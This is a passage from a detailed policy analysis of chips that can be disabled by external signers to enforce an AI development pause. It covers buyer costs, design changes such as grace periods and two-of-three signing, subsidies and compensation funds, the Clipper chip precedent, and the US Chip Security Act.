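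Those figures describe today's market, and disableable chips would take years to reach customers. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If Nvidia's output stayed at its estimated 2028 level, that would be 11% to 15% of the two companies' combined output. Nvidia would still dominate the market, but too much new compute would be uncontrolled to achieve the 90% cut that Vitalik Buterin wants. A pause could therefore fail even if no customer outside China switched suppliers. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, which would lower Huawei's share.

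### A control that opens a market

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a disclosed control might win customers. If Washington would license a chip for Indonesia only when it could be stopped, an Indonesian cloud company that turned it down would face a long wait or have to settle for a worse chip.

A buyer can compare the income lost to stops with the income lost while waiting for an uncontrolled chip. Suppose a chip earns the same amount every month for five years, and a delayed delivery shortens that period. Stops that cost 1.4% of income lose as much as a delay of about 25 days, and stops that cost 7% lose as much as a delay of about four months. A buyer who expected to wait longer than the equivalent delay for the uncontrolled chip would do better with the disableable one.

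A lot of money is at stake. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, although chips often end up somewhere other than where Nvidia bills for them.

Gomes makes a related case about AI models that anyone can download. He argues that denying access pushes demand towards smugglers, offshore providers and other channels that nobody can audit, and that checks built into chips could allow wider access more safely. Most of his evidence comes from export controls, where the buyer can't legally get the chip at all. A buyer who can legally get a chip with an unwelcome condition has much less reason to turn to a smuggler.

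Buyers have to believe that a chip's control does only what the maker claims, so outsiders need to check it. Customers can check only part of Nvidia's monitoring software. They can read its code, but it reports to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid, and they can't see what happens to the data there. Nvidia has also not said how it will verify locations during audits. To check chips that stop without outside approval, inspectors would need access to the circuit design and to the procedures of those who sign the approvals.

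Beijing's treatment of the H20 suggests that disclosure would not open a market the buyer's own government had closed. The government that issues export licences would also have to accept the control as sufficient. If it still delayed shipments for months, the buyer would take on the control's drawbacks and get nothing in return.

### How many suppliers the rule covers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The quality of the best uncontrolled chip depends largely on how many of these companies a rule covers. The gap in the top row of this table is an illustration.

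| Whose chips must be disableable | Best new uncontrolled chip | Likely choice of a buyer who counts only money |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's only | An AMD or Google chip, perhaps 10% worse | Close; a cautious buyer might switch |
| All four American companies' | An Ascend, about 70% worse for training and hard to get | The disableable chip for training; less clear for running finished models |
| All five companies' | A smaller maker's chip | The disableable chip |

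If only Nvidia had to make chips that stop without outside approval, it would pay for the control and lose customers to its competitors. It would therefore have a strong reason to resist, even if it would not mind a rule that applied to everyone. Customers might not switch quickly, because AMD, Google and Amazon depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and much the same memory suppliers as Nvidia. American law could cover all four American companies, but a rule that covered Huawei would need Beijing's agreement.

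Coverage could also have geographic gaps. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would apply to advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland. If a rule on disableable chips had the same scope, an American neocloud could keep buying uncontrolled chips while its foreign competitors could not. Customers who wanted guaranteed uptime would then have a reason to rent in the United States.

### What early switching would look like

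Buyers would probably stockpile uncontrolled chips before they switched to alternatives. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips by Epoch AI's estimate. A similar rush for the last uncontrolled Nvidia chips would show that buyers disliked the control, and would leave them with a large stock of chips that could run without outside approval.

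Second-hand chip prices would be a more precise guide. If two chips were identical except that only one needed approval, the difference in price would show how much buyers expected the approvals to cost them. A buyer who expected stops to take 7% of its income would accept total costs up to about 7.5% higher for the chip that could not be stopped. If the gap stayed near 1%, the lost-market argument would look weak.

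The first signs of buyers switching to Huawei would be software changes and small foreign orders. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei has been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Regular large shipments there, or developers outside China rewriting their programs for Ascend chips, would be strong evidence of switching, especially if the same companies could have bought Nvidia's chips. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training models on the 950DT in 2027, but that would be weaker evidence because they have few other legal options.

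Market shares in China are a poor guide because the estimates conflict. The research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34% and Huawei at 28%, according to Lupa.cz, while Xu said Huawei was ahead but gave no data. Huawei's revenue growth is weak evidence of fast switching. It expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, but Nvidia's data-centre business earns that much in about ten days. Growth in outside sales of Google's TPUs would not prove much either, because Broadcom planned those sales when no maker was selling chips that could be disabled and Nvidia's were already in short supply.

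## Changing the design to make it easier to accept

Most changes a seller could offer would make accidental stops rarer, but those stops cost less than ordered pauses. For the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators, late signatures cost about 0.02% of income a year, or 0.4% with service credits, while a 1% yearly chance of an ordered pause costs 1.4%. Changes that reduce the cost of an ordered pause usually let more chips run during it, which weakens the pause. A seller should therefore start with changes that prevent accidental stops without weakening an ordered pause.

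### Giving late signatures more time

A longer approval period gives signers fewer deadlines to miss. With three required signers, each on time 99.9% of the time, signing every four weeks instead of every week would cut the chance of at least one lapse a year from about 14% to 3.8%. But chips could then run for up to four weeks after the signers decided on a pause.

A grace period serves the same purpose while weakening the pause less. Suppose late signatures arrive 12 hours late on average, and longer delays are steadily rarer (an exponential distribution). Then only about one late signature in 400 would be more than three days late.

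| Approval period | Grace period | Chance of a lapse in a year | Longest wait before a pause takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | None | 14% | 1 week |
| 4 weeks | None | 3.8% | 4 weeks |
| 1 week | 3 days | 0.04% | 10 days |
| 1 week | 4 weeks | Almost none | 5 weeks |

With four weeks' grace, a late signature would almost never stop a chip. The remaining risk would come from problems that engineers can't fix in a month, such as a war or a signer whose members can't agree on its budget. These are more common than the exponential assumption implies, so a month's grace protects buyers better than three days.

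The drawback of the grace period is that an ordered pause would start four weeks late. Four weeks is only about 5% of an 18-month pause, but a developer who saw the pause coming could use that time to finish training the model that had alarmed the signers. Signers could not avoid the delay by ordering the chips to stop early, because the owner could block the order. If a law required owners to shut down their chips during the grace period, the delay would matter only where owners ignored the law.

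Grace periods help neoclouds most, since a 12-hour lapse could cost the example fleet's owner $58 million in credits. But they do little to offset the $3.4 billion loss from the pause itself, because four more weeks of rent would be worth about $184 million.

The signers could also start with long periods and shorten them as AI became more dangerous. Petrie and colleagues propose this for compulsory firmware updates, with an interval that authorities could shorten or lengthen. But a chip that had just received a four-week approval would not need another for four weeks, so a shorter period would be slow to take effect. A buyer would also want a guaranteed minimum period, since the seller's concession could otherwise be withdrawn after the sale.

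Notice before a pause would help customers save their work and let hospitals and banks make other arrangements. It would also help electricity grids, because ten million chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each would otherwise cut demand by 14 gigawatts at about the same time. A day or two would be enough for most of this. Longer notice mainly benefits lenders and customers who need to renegotiate contracts, but like a grace period, it gives developers a chance to rush their work before the pause.

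Buyers who separately negotiated weekly approvals, four weeks' grace and four weeks' notice could delay a pause by nine weeks. The signers could provide similar protection with a delay of about five weeks by publishing each weekly signature four weeks before the chips need it. If a signature failed to appear, everyone would know a month before any chip stopped, and a signer with a broken machine would have that month to fix it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for voluntary commitments, in which parties would renew early so that others could see if one was about to back out. Signing early would be simple with Vitalik Buterin's shared signatures, provided each chip could tell which week it was. It would not work with licences that depend on a random number the chip has not yet generated.

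### Restarts that depend on the signers

In Petrie's design, the chip would also lose its grace period whenever it lost power, because its allowance restarts at zero. Routine maintenance, such as restarting a server to replace a part, would therefore depend on the signers.

The burden of requiring approval after a restart depends on how quickly the authorising body responds. If each of the example fleet's 12,500 servers restarted once a month, there would be 150,000 restarts a year. With an automatic approval service available 99.9% of the time, about 150 of those restarts would coincide with an outage, and the operator would hardly notice. But if officials signed approvals only once a week, a restarted server would wait three and a half days on average. The fleet would lose about 12% of its operating time, or $280 million a year, which is more than the expected loss from a 5% yearly chance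 of a pause.

Such licences therefore need a signing service that runs day and night, and keys are easier to steal from a connected service than from a vault. Shared weekly signatures would avoid this problem, because a restarted chip could reload the current week's signature.

The chip maker can't simply let each chip run for a day without approval after it powers on, because an owner could restart its chips every morning and run them indefinitely during a pause.

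Stored approvals are a better answer. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that runs in firmware. When the chip starts, it checks its memory, which could hold several licences, for an unused one. Each licence names one chip and carries a number that must be higher than any the chip has used before, so an owner can't use it twice. A restart still wipes out the rest of the current licence, but the chip can move straight to the next.

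The chip needs protected memory to record which licences it has used, and existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip could use a licence every 18 days for five years. Monthly restarts alone would use 60 of those bits. Petrie suggests making each licence last longer, which lengthens the delay before a pause.

One variant of his later security blocks leaves more room for restarts. It replaces the random number with the block's identity and a running count of licences. He estimates that 2,000 bits of write-once memory would cover daily licences for five years, which leaves about 170 bits for restarts, or one every ten or eleven days. Because the authorising body could predict the next few numbers, it could presumably sign several licences in advance, which is impossible with random numbers.

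Stored approvals would especially help defence ministries and others with closed networks. Licences signed in advance would only need to travel inwards, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that licences can reach a site with no internet connection on physical media. Petrie's random-number design has a further difficulty on closed networks, because each chip must first send out about 10 kilobytes of numbers. For 100,000 chips that is a gigabyte per round, and he acknowledges that owners may worry about secrets leaking out with it.

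An owner with a large stock of licences could ignore a pause until the licences ran out. Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before the authorising body issues new ones. Limiting the stock would also help. Ten stored one-day licences would cover nearly a year of monthly restarts, and would let an owner run for at most ten days after a pause began.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

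*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for a chip that shuts down or runs at reduced capacity when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the American research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its performance.

A higher floor, such as 5% or 10%, would greatly reduce the cost of an ordered pause to the buyer. If rents rose to 4.5 times their normal level, an owner whose chips ran at 5% would keep about 22% of its income instead of none. The borrower in the earlier example, with its $4.35 billion loan, normally had about $104 million a month after running costs. Keeping 22% of that, or $23 million, would cover the monthly interest of about $18 million throughout the pause. Neoclouds and their lenders would therefore value a slowdown more than any grace period.

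Slowing the chips also uses up much of the 10% of the world's compute that may keep running during the pause, because whatever computing the slowed chips can still do counts towards that limit, as does every uncontrolled chip.

| Speed once approval has expired | Largest share of the world's compute that can be uncontrolled if a pause is to cut 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
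| 10% | None |

A 10% floor works only if every accelerator in the world can be disabled, which won't happen. A 5% floor is possible but leaves little room for old, military and Chinese chips. A 1% floor would weaken the pause very little, but at the same rents chip owners would keep only 4.5% of their normal income.

A fixed percentage also leaves the most compute with the largest owners. With a 5% floor, a developer with a million chips would keep the equivalent of 50,000, about three times as many as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model. The limit on cluster size in Petrie and colleagues' baseline mode would address this better, but each chip would have to check that its cluster had only a slow connection to the outside.

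They also describe an arrangement in which most chips that run finished models would never need a licence. Authorities would sign popular models as safe, chips in baseline mode would run only those, and a company would apply for a licence only when it wanted to develop something new. This answers nearly every objection from a bank or hospital that uses existing models, because a late signature would not affect such a buyer. The pause would then stop only new models.

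A chip limited to 5% of its normal output would be more useful running at full speed for 72 minutes a day than running slowly all day. At a constant 5% speed, a payment check that normally takes a tenth of a second would take two seconds. An operator could divide its fleet into 20 groups and run them in turn, so that some chips were always running at full speed. Each chip would need a protected clock to enforce the time limit.

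### Exemptions for hospitals and other essential services

An exemption for hospitals would answer the objection that a pause could endanger patients. Governments would want it as much as hospitals would. But many hospitals rent their compute from a cloud company, so the exemption would have to apply to the cloud company's chips, which could also do any other work. During a pause, an exempt H100 might rent for between $12 and $55 an hour instead of $2.74, so cloud companies would have a strong reason to describe as many chips as possible as hospital equipment.

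Exempt chips and slowed chips also count toward the same 10% limit. If 5% of the world's compute was uncontrolled and every other chip slowed to 5% of its normal speed, about 9.8% of compute would be left. Exempting another 1% for essential services would raise that to 10.7%, and the pause would miss its target.

A seller could offer essential services priority instead of exempt chips. If chips slow down rather than stop, a government can require operators to serve hospitals and emergency services first from the remaining capacity. This would protect patients unless essential services needed more than the slowed chips could supply, so governments would have to work out those needs before the pause.

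### Letting two signers outvote the third

If any two of three signatures were enough, a lapse would require two signers to be late in the same week. If each signer is on time in 99.9% of weeks, the chance of a lapse in a year is about 0.02%, compared with 14% when all three must sign. The expected loss from 12-hour lapses would fall from about $510,000 a year to about $500. An attacker would also have to prevent two signers from signing to stop the chips.

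The 0.02% figure assumes that signers fail independently. If one late signature in ten came from a shared fault that delayed all three, the yearly chance of a lapse would be about 0.5%. The signers would need separate equipment and network providers for the design to get most of the benefit of having three.

The change also makes needless ordered pauses less likely. Suppose each signer has a 1% chance each year of refusing when there is no real danger. The chance of a needless pause is about 3% a year if all three must sign, and about 0.03% if any two are enough. Buyers may value this more than the protection against lapses, because ordered pauses cost them so much more.

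Requiring approval from only two of the three signers would let any two keep the chips running against the third. Suppose each signer has an 80% chance of refusing in a real emergency. If they decided independently, the chance of a pause would be 99% when all three must approve and 90% when two approvals are enough. In practice the signers would see the same evidence and talk to each other, so the gap could be larger or smaller.

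Under a simple two-of-three rule, two bodies with military ties could outvote the civilian one that Buterin requires. A compromise would require signatures from the civilian body and one of the other two.

| Signatures needed each week | Chance of a lapse in a year | Who can start a pause |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | Any one signer |
| The civilian body and one other | 5% | The civilian body alone, or the other two together |
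| Any two of three | 0.02% | Any two signers |
| Any four of five | 0.05% | Any two signers |

Researchers on hardware controls lean towards the looser rules. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions a rule under which two-thirds of approved regulators would have to sign. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, advise caution with checks that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A rule that all three must sign would instead let any one of them stop the chips by refusing. Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to sign before a large training run, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer among the open questions. One answer is to let the others go ahead without it.

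The looser rule would help almost every buyer. It would appeal especially to governments that want a vote and fear that a rival might capture one signer.

### Published designs, inspection and faults

Publishing the design and letting outsiders inspect the chips would address Beijing's suspicion that the manufacturer had hidden something in them. This would barely weaken the pause because, in Petrie's main design, the chip stores only a public key, leaving attackers who study the circuit no secret to steal.

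Petrie wants auditors, and the "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses, to have no ties to the chip makers, who may prioritise low costs and satisfied customers. He also proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips contained an unauthorised change, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. At $30,000 a chip, destroying the sample would cost about $9 million.

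Inspectors would still have to recognise the change when they saw it. According to Baker and colleagues, checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design is an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, inspection would reassure a government that mildly distrusted the maker, but probably not Beijing.

Outside testing would also help with faults, which matter to cloud companies as much as to governments. If a chip has 10,000 security blocks and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips would fail each year, or 1,000 in the example fleet. If the chance were one in a billion, the fleet would lose about one chip a year. Petrie thinks designers can control this risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. Ansari points out that in Petrie and colleagues' design, one extra processor handles all the data going into and out of each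 accelerator, so the accelerator is useless if that processor fails. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

Protections against tampering could also stop a chip by mistake. Petrie suggests circuits that reset the allowance to zero when they detect an attack on the chip's power supply, and an ordinary voltage dip might set them off. Petrie and colleagues' sealed enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys if it detected an intruder, and could also destroy the chip permanently. A buyer should ask for a milder response, such as a demand for a new licence, so that a false alarm would not cost it a $30,000 chip, though this would give a physical attacker more attempts.

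### How long new chips would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a trial version of his firmware design in three months and a robust one in six, and that it could reach new and existing chips within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021. However, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed one of those limits, and a similar mistake could undermine his design.

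Chips with stronger protection would take much longer. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari adds about four years for enough of the new chips to enter service. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would be in service between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical companion to Petrie and colleagues' study, argues that such a system would be most useful if it could be deployed by 2027, which now looks out of reach for anything but firmware.

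Because of these delays, buyers should first negotiate the features that designers have to settle before manufacture: the memory that survives a power cut, the slow mode and the response to tampering. Buyers who want to change these need to ask years before they buy. Signers can change the approval period, the notice and probably the number of signatures after the chips are in service.

CNAS also suggests that governments could require the security features but leave them unused until they were needed. While the features are off, buyers face no risk from a lapse in approval. But if turning them on takes a firmware update, owners could refuse it, unless the chip stops working without regular updates.

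### What each change costs the pause

| Change | Objection it answers | Who gains most | Cost to the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval every four weeks | Late signatures | Cloud companies | Up to three more weeks' delay |
| Three-day grace period | Late signatures, network faults | Neoclouds | Three days' delay |
| Four-week grace period | Long failures and disputes among signers | Neoclouds and their lenders | Four weeks' delay |
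| Ten stored one-day licences | Restarts that need approval | Closed sites, cloud companies | Up to ten days' delay |
| Slowdown to 5% | Total loss of income | Neoclouds, companies running finished models | Up to 5% of compute keeps running |
| Slowdown to 10% | Total loss of income | The same | Puts a 90% cut out of reach |
| Exemption for essential services | Danger to the public | Hospitals, governments | All exempt compute keeps running, and owners will try to widen the exemption |
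| Two of three signatures | Dependence on every signer | Almost everyone | Two signers can block a pause |
| Four weeks' notice | Sudden stops | Customers and lenders | Four weeks' delay, unless early signatures already provide it |
| Published design and inspection | Hidden switches, faults | Sovereign buyers | Almost none |

Published designs with outside inspection weaken the pause least, followed by the three-day grace period and a small stock of restart licences. The two-of-three rule doesn't delay the pause or allow any extra computing during it. It is the best offer a seller could make if people who want a pause trust at least two of the signers to order one.

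## Paying, rewarding or obliging buyers to accept

Better signing rules would do little to reduce the cost of an ordered pause, which is most of what a buyer expects to lose. A government that wanted buyers to accept chips that can be disabled could pay them for that loss, offer them something worth more, or require the chips by law.

### What a subsidy would cost

At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, a 1% yearly chance of an 18-month pause costs the example fleet about $342 per chip each year, or $1,700 over a five-year life. A 5% chance costs about $8,600 over five years. At $3 an hour, the five-year costs would be about $1,900 and $9,400. If a government paid the five-year cost with each purchase, a buyer who accepted the estimated probability and only wanted to cover the loss would have no reason to refuse.

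New chips are much faster than the H100s in the example. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 23 million H100s, so the average new chip is about as powerful as four H100s. Four H100s would rent for about $11 an hour, close to SpaceX's reduced price for Blackwell chips. The subsidy should therefore rise with a chip's computing power.

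| Yearly chance of a pause | Subsidy per H100-equivalent | Cost for a year of Nvidia's sales | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,700 | $39 billion | About a tenth |
| 5% | $8,600 | $197 billion | Nearly half |

The subsidy could be smaller if, in four pauses out of five, the law would have shut the same data centres anyway, three months later than the chips. The chips would then add the full 18 months' loss in one pause out of five and three months' loss in the other four, which averages about a third of the full loss. The subsidy at a 1% chance would fall to about $13 billion a year. For comparison, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to American chip factories, spread over several years.

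The US government has paid buyers to adopt a new technology before. From 2011 it paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records, and from 2015 it cut some payments to those who hadn't. It spent more than $35 billion, and the share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from about 9% in 2008 to about 84% in 2015. But many of the systems could not exchange records with each other, because the early payments mainly rewarded hospitals for having a system and using it for certain tasks.

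A chip subsidy could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 uncontrolled chips and takes the subsidy on 100,000 disableable ones of the same power. A pause would only halve its compute, although the government had paid the full subsidy. Payment should therefore depend on the share of the buyer's whole fleet that signers could stop, which would give the company a reason to retire its old chips. A subsidy large enough to persuade the most worried buyers would overpay everyone else, and in a shortage the chip maker could take much of the excess by raising its price.

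### A fund that pays only after a pause

A government could instead promise to replace the income owners lose during a pause. If five years of Nvidia's sales at the 2026 rate were in service, or 115 million H100-equivalents, an 18-month pause would cost owners about $3.9 trillion in rent. At a 1% chance of a pause each year, the promise would cost the government an average of $39 billion a year, the same as the subsidy.

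The government would expect the fund to cost less than a subsidy if buyers think a pause is more likely than it does, and more if they think a pause is less likely. For example, if buyers put the yearly chance at 5% and the government puts it at 1%, a subsidy would have to be $8,600 per H100-equivalent to persuade buyers, while the government would expect a promise to cost it only $1,700. The two sides don't have to agree on the probability, which helps because nobody can measure it.

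But a buyer will value the promise only as far as it expects the government to keep it. The $3.9 trillion is about three-quarters of US federal revenue in 2025, and it would be due in an emergency. A buyer who thought there was an even chance of payment would value the promise at half its full value.

A levy on chip sales could not fill the fund quickly. Each year's sales would add about $790 billion of possible claims, so a levy that raised $39 billion a year would cover about 5% of them during the first five years. Taxpayers would have to guarantee the rest, as they do where the state reinsures terrorism risk.

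A fund that promised to pay only the interest on buyers' loans would be more believable than one that promised to replace their lost earnings. In the earlier example of a $4.35 billion loan, 18 months of interest came to about $325 million, roughly a sixth of the $1.9 billion or so that the chips would have earned after running costs. Paying the interest would keep many lenders patient, although operators would still have to find money for buildings and staff.

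Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors shows how long compensation can take when the terms aren't settled beforehand. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government shut eight reactors almost at once and set early closing dates for the others. The utilities sued, and in 2016 the constitutional court ruled that they deserved some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. A neocloud with monthly loan payments could not wait ten years, so the law would need to fix the compensation formula and payment dates before the chips went on sale.

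The formula could also lead owners to lobby for a pause. If rents had fallen to $1.50 an hour and the fund still paid $2.74, owners would profit from one. Basing payments on the market rent from shortly before the pause would avoid this. Even a fund that repaid owners in full would not compensate their customers, who might lose $4 for every $1 of rent.

### The Clipper chip and government orders

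Governments can also create demand by buying the chips themselves. The American government tried this with the Clipper chip, which Nvidia now cites as a warning.

In 1992 AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. Officials feared that police could no longer tap the calls of criminals who used it, and they persuaded AT&T to build it around a chip designed by the National Security Agency. The White House announced the plan on 16 April 1993. It relied on escrow, meaning that third parties held copies of the keys, and it worked like this:

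1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own secret key and split a copy into two parts. One government standards agency held one part, and an office of the Treasury held the other.
2. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a new key for that call only.
3. Each chip sent a block of data alongside the encrypted speech. The block contained the call's key, locked with the chip's own secret key, and the chip's serial number.
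4. Police with legal authority would read the serial number, collect both parts of that chip's secret key, unlock the call's key and listen.

The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Officials hoped that government orders would lower the price and that companies would buy compatible devices. In February 1994 the government made the design a voluntary federal standard. Few private customers bought the devices. Total sales seem to have stayed below 20,000, and by 1996 the plan had effectively ended.

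Customers had better choices, including free encryption software with no escrow. Foreign companies had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not test it properly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratory, found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip checked the extra block of data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a modified device could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 40 minutes on his test hardware, which was too slow for most calls, but it would have let people send encrypted messages that police could not read.

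Government orders for accelerators would also be small compared with the market. South Korea's 250,000 GPUs amount to about 4% of Nvidia's production in 2026. Orders of that size could pay for a first production run and build the record of on-time signatures that lenders would want, but they would not persuade the hyperscalers. Universities and weather centres are the most likely first customers. Private buyers would notice if a government bought chips that can be disabled for its universities and uncontrolled ones for its army.

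Misuse of a disclosed off-switch would be easier to notice than misuse of escrowed keys. An official who abused Clipper's keys could have listened to a call without the victim ever knowing, whereas owners would see their chips stop if a signer wrongly withheld approval, and could protest within days. Money can also make up for lost computing time more easily than for a leaked secret.

However, Clipper carried much less risk of downtime. Its telephones would have kept working even if both escrow offices had been destroyed, whereas disableable chips would stop once their last approvals ran out. Disableable chips would be easier to launch in one respect, because a Clipper device was useless unless the person at the other end had one too.

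### Easier exports as a reward

Policy researchers, including those at the Center for a New American Security, have argued that built-in controls could let the US government relax its export rules for buyers it trusts. This reward costs taxpayers almost nothing, and getting a licence four months sooner makes up for losing 7% of a chip's income to stops.

Congress has taken up part of the idea. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill about tracking exported chips, expresses the hope that security features will allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to American partners. It and later versions ask the Commerce Department to report any export rules that it recommends loosening for chips with the features. Buyers could not rely on a recommendation, because the department would not have to act on it.

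The Clinton administration tried a similar reward after Clipper failed. From January 1997 it let companies export moderate-strength encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let authorised people retrieve the keys. Dozens of companies submitted plans, but few customers wanted the products. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits, and key recovery had not come into general use. The companies were rewarded for a promise, so chip makers should receive a licence only for chips that already contain the control.

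More recently, the US government attached conditions to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, though none of them concerned switching chips off. President Trump said that 25% would go to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the rule adopted the core principles of his earlier proposal to put American customers ahead of Chinese ones.

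Nvidia accepted the terms. If the 25% applies to revenue, Nvidia would have paid about $600 million on its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October. The 25% is a much larger share than the 7% of income that a buyer would expect to lose to stops if the yearly chance of a pause were 5%. A seller will evidently pay heavily to get into a market as large as China's.

However, Beijing had not agreed to the terms, and it limited Chinese buyers' purchases. Washington did not stay committed either. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 in January to tighten licensing, the White House's AI adviser publicly opposed the bill, and by November Nvidia had stopped the sales. A buyer who accepted a permanent off-switch in return for easier exports could never reverse that decision, even if a later government withdrew the easier exports. The buyer should ask for a law that guarantees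 repairs and replacements for the life of the chips.

American buyers need no export licence, so this reward would not apply to them. An earlier place in the queue for scarce chips might work instead, but Nvidia would probably resist any rule about whom to serve first. Eastland reports that in 2025 the company led a successful campaign to remove Banks's proposal from the annual defence bill. Banks put the cost of Nvidia's lobbying at $5 million.

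### Requiring the control by law

In 1994 Congress achieved by law much of what the government had failed to achieve by buying Clipper telephones. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap with a court order, and it authorised $500 million to help upgrade old equipment. The companies missed the first deadline, which regulators extended, but eventually complied. Customers could not avoid tappable networks by switching to another American telephone company, because the law covered them all.

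The law also gave attackers a target at every company. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecoms companies and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. A law that put chips that can be disabled in every data centre would make the signers equally attractive targets.

The Chip Security Act is much narrower. It concerns where exported chips are and whether smugglers have diverted them. The 2025 bill defines a chip security mechanism as any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which is broad enough to include an off-switch. The latest public draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), keeps that definition and adds examples, including regular inspections, signed statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location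 checks that use a chip's response to a signal.

The deadlines also grew longer between the two versions.

| Step | May 2025 bill | June 2026 draft | Latest date if the act became law at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on suitable mechanisms | None | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | None | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | One year | End of 2027 |
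| Commerce studies stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if it finds them appropriate, within two years of the study | Optional, within two years of the study | End of 2030 |

In the critical blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. He also objects that inspections need only be periodic, so smugglers who knew the date could move their chips back in time. The Commerce Department could choose location checks instead, and the draft lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies.

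### Does the act touch disabling?

The 2025 Chip Security Act bill would require the Commerce Department to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interpreted this as covering slower performance or a kill switch.

The June 2026 draft drops that study. It also adds that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce would not have to require hardware changes for location checks either. This wording removes any duty to require an off-switch but does not expressly forbid one, and it leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. A future administration could try to use those powers to require chips that can be disabled, but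 it could not claim that Congress had directed it to.

The chip industry objected even to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

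His account is second-hand and he supports the bill, but it fits well with Nvidia's later decision to make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Legislators therefore have some reason to discount the industry's claims about tracking. An objection that disableable chips are untested would be much stronger, because Petrie's security blocks would need new silicon that nobody has made yet.

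The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill a House committee approved in March would cost the government only $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. It expects companies' costs from the bill's information requests to stay below $214 million a year. That figure leaves out the cost of adding the mechanisms, because the budget office does not count a condition on an export licence as a mandate.

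### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In July senators added it to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Senate then failed to start debate for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its own defence bill 219–206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), but that version had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

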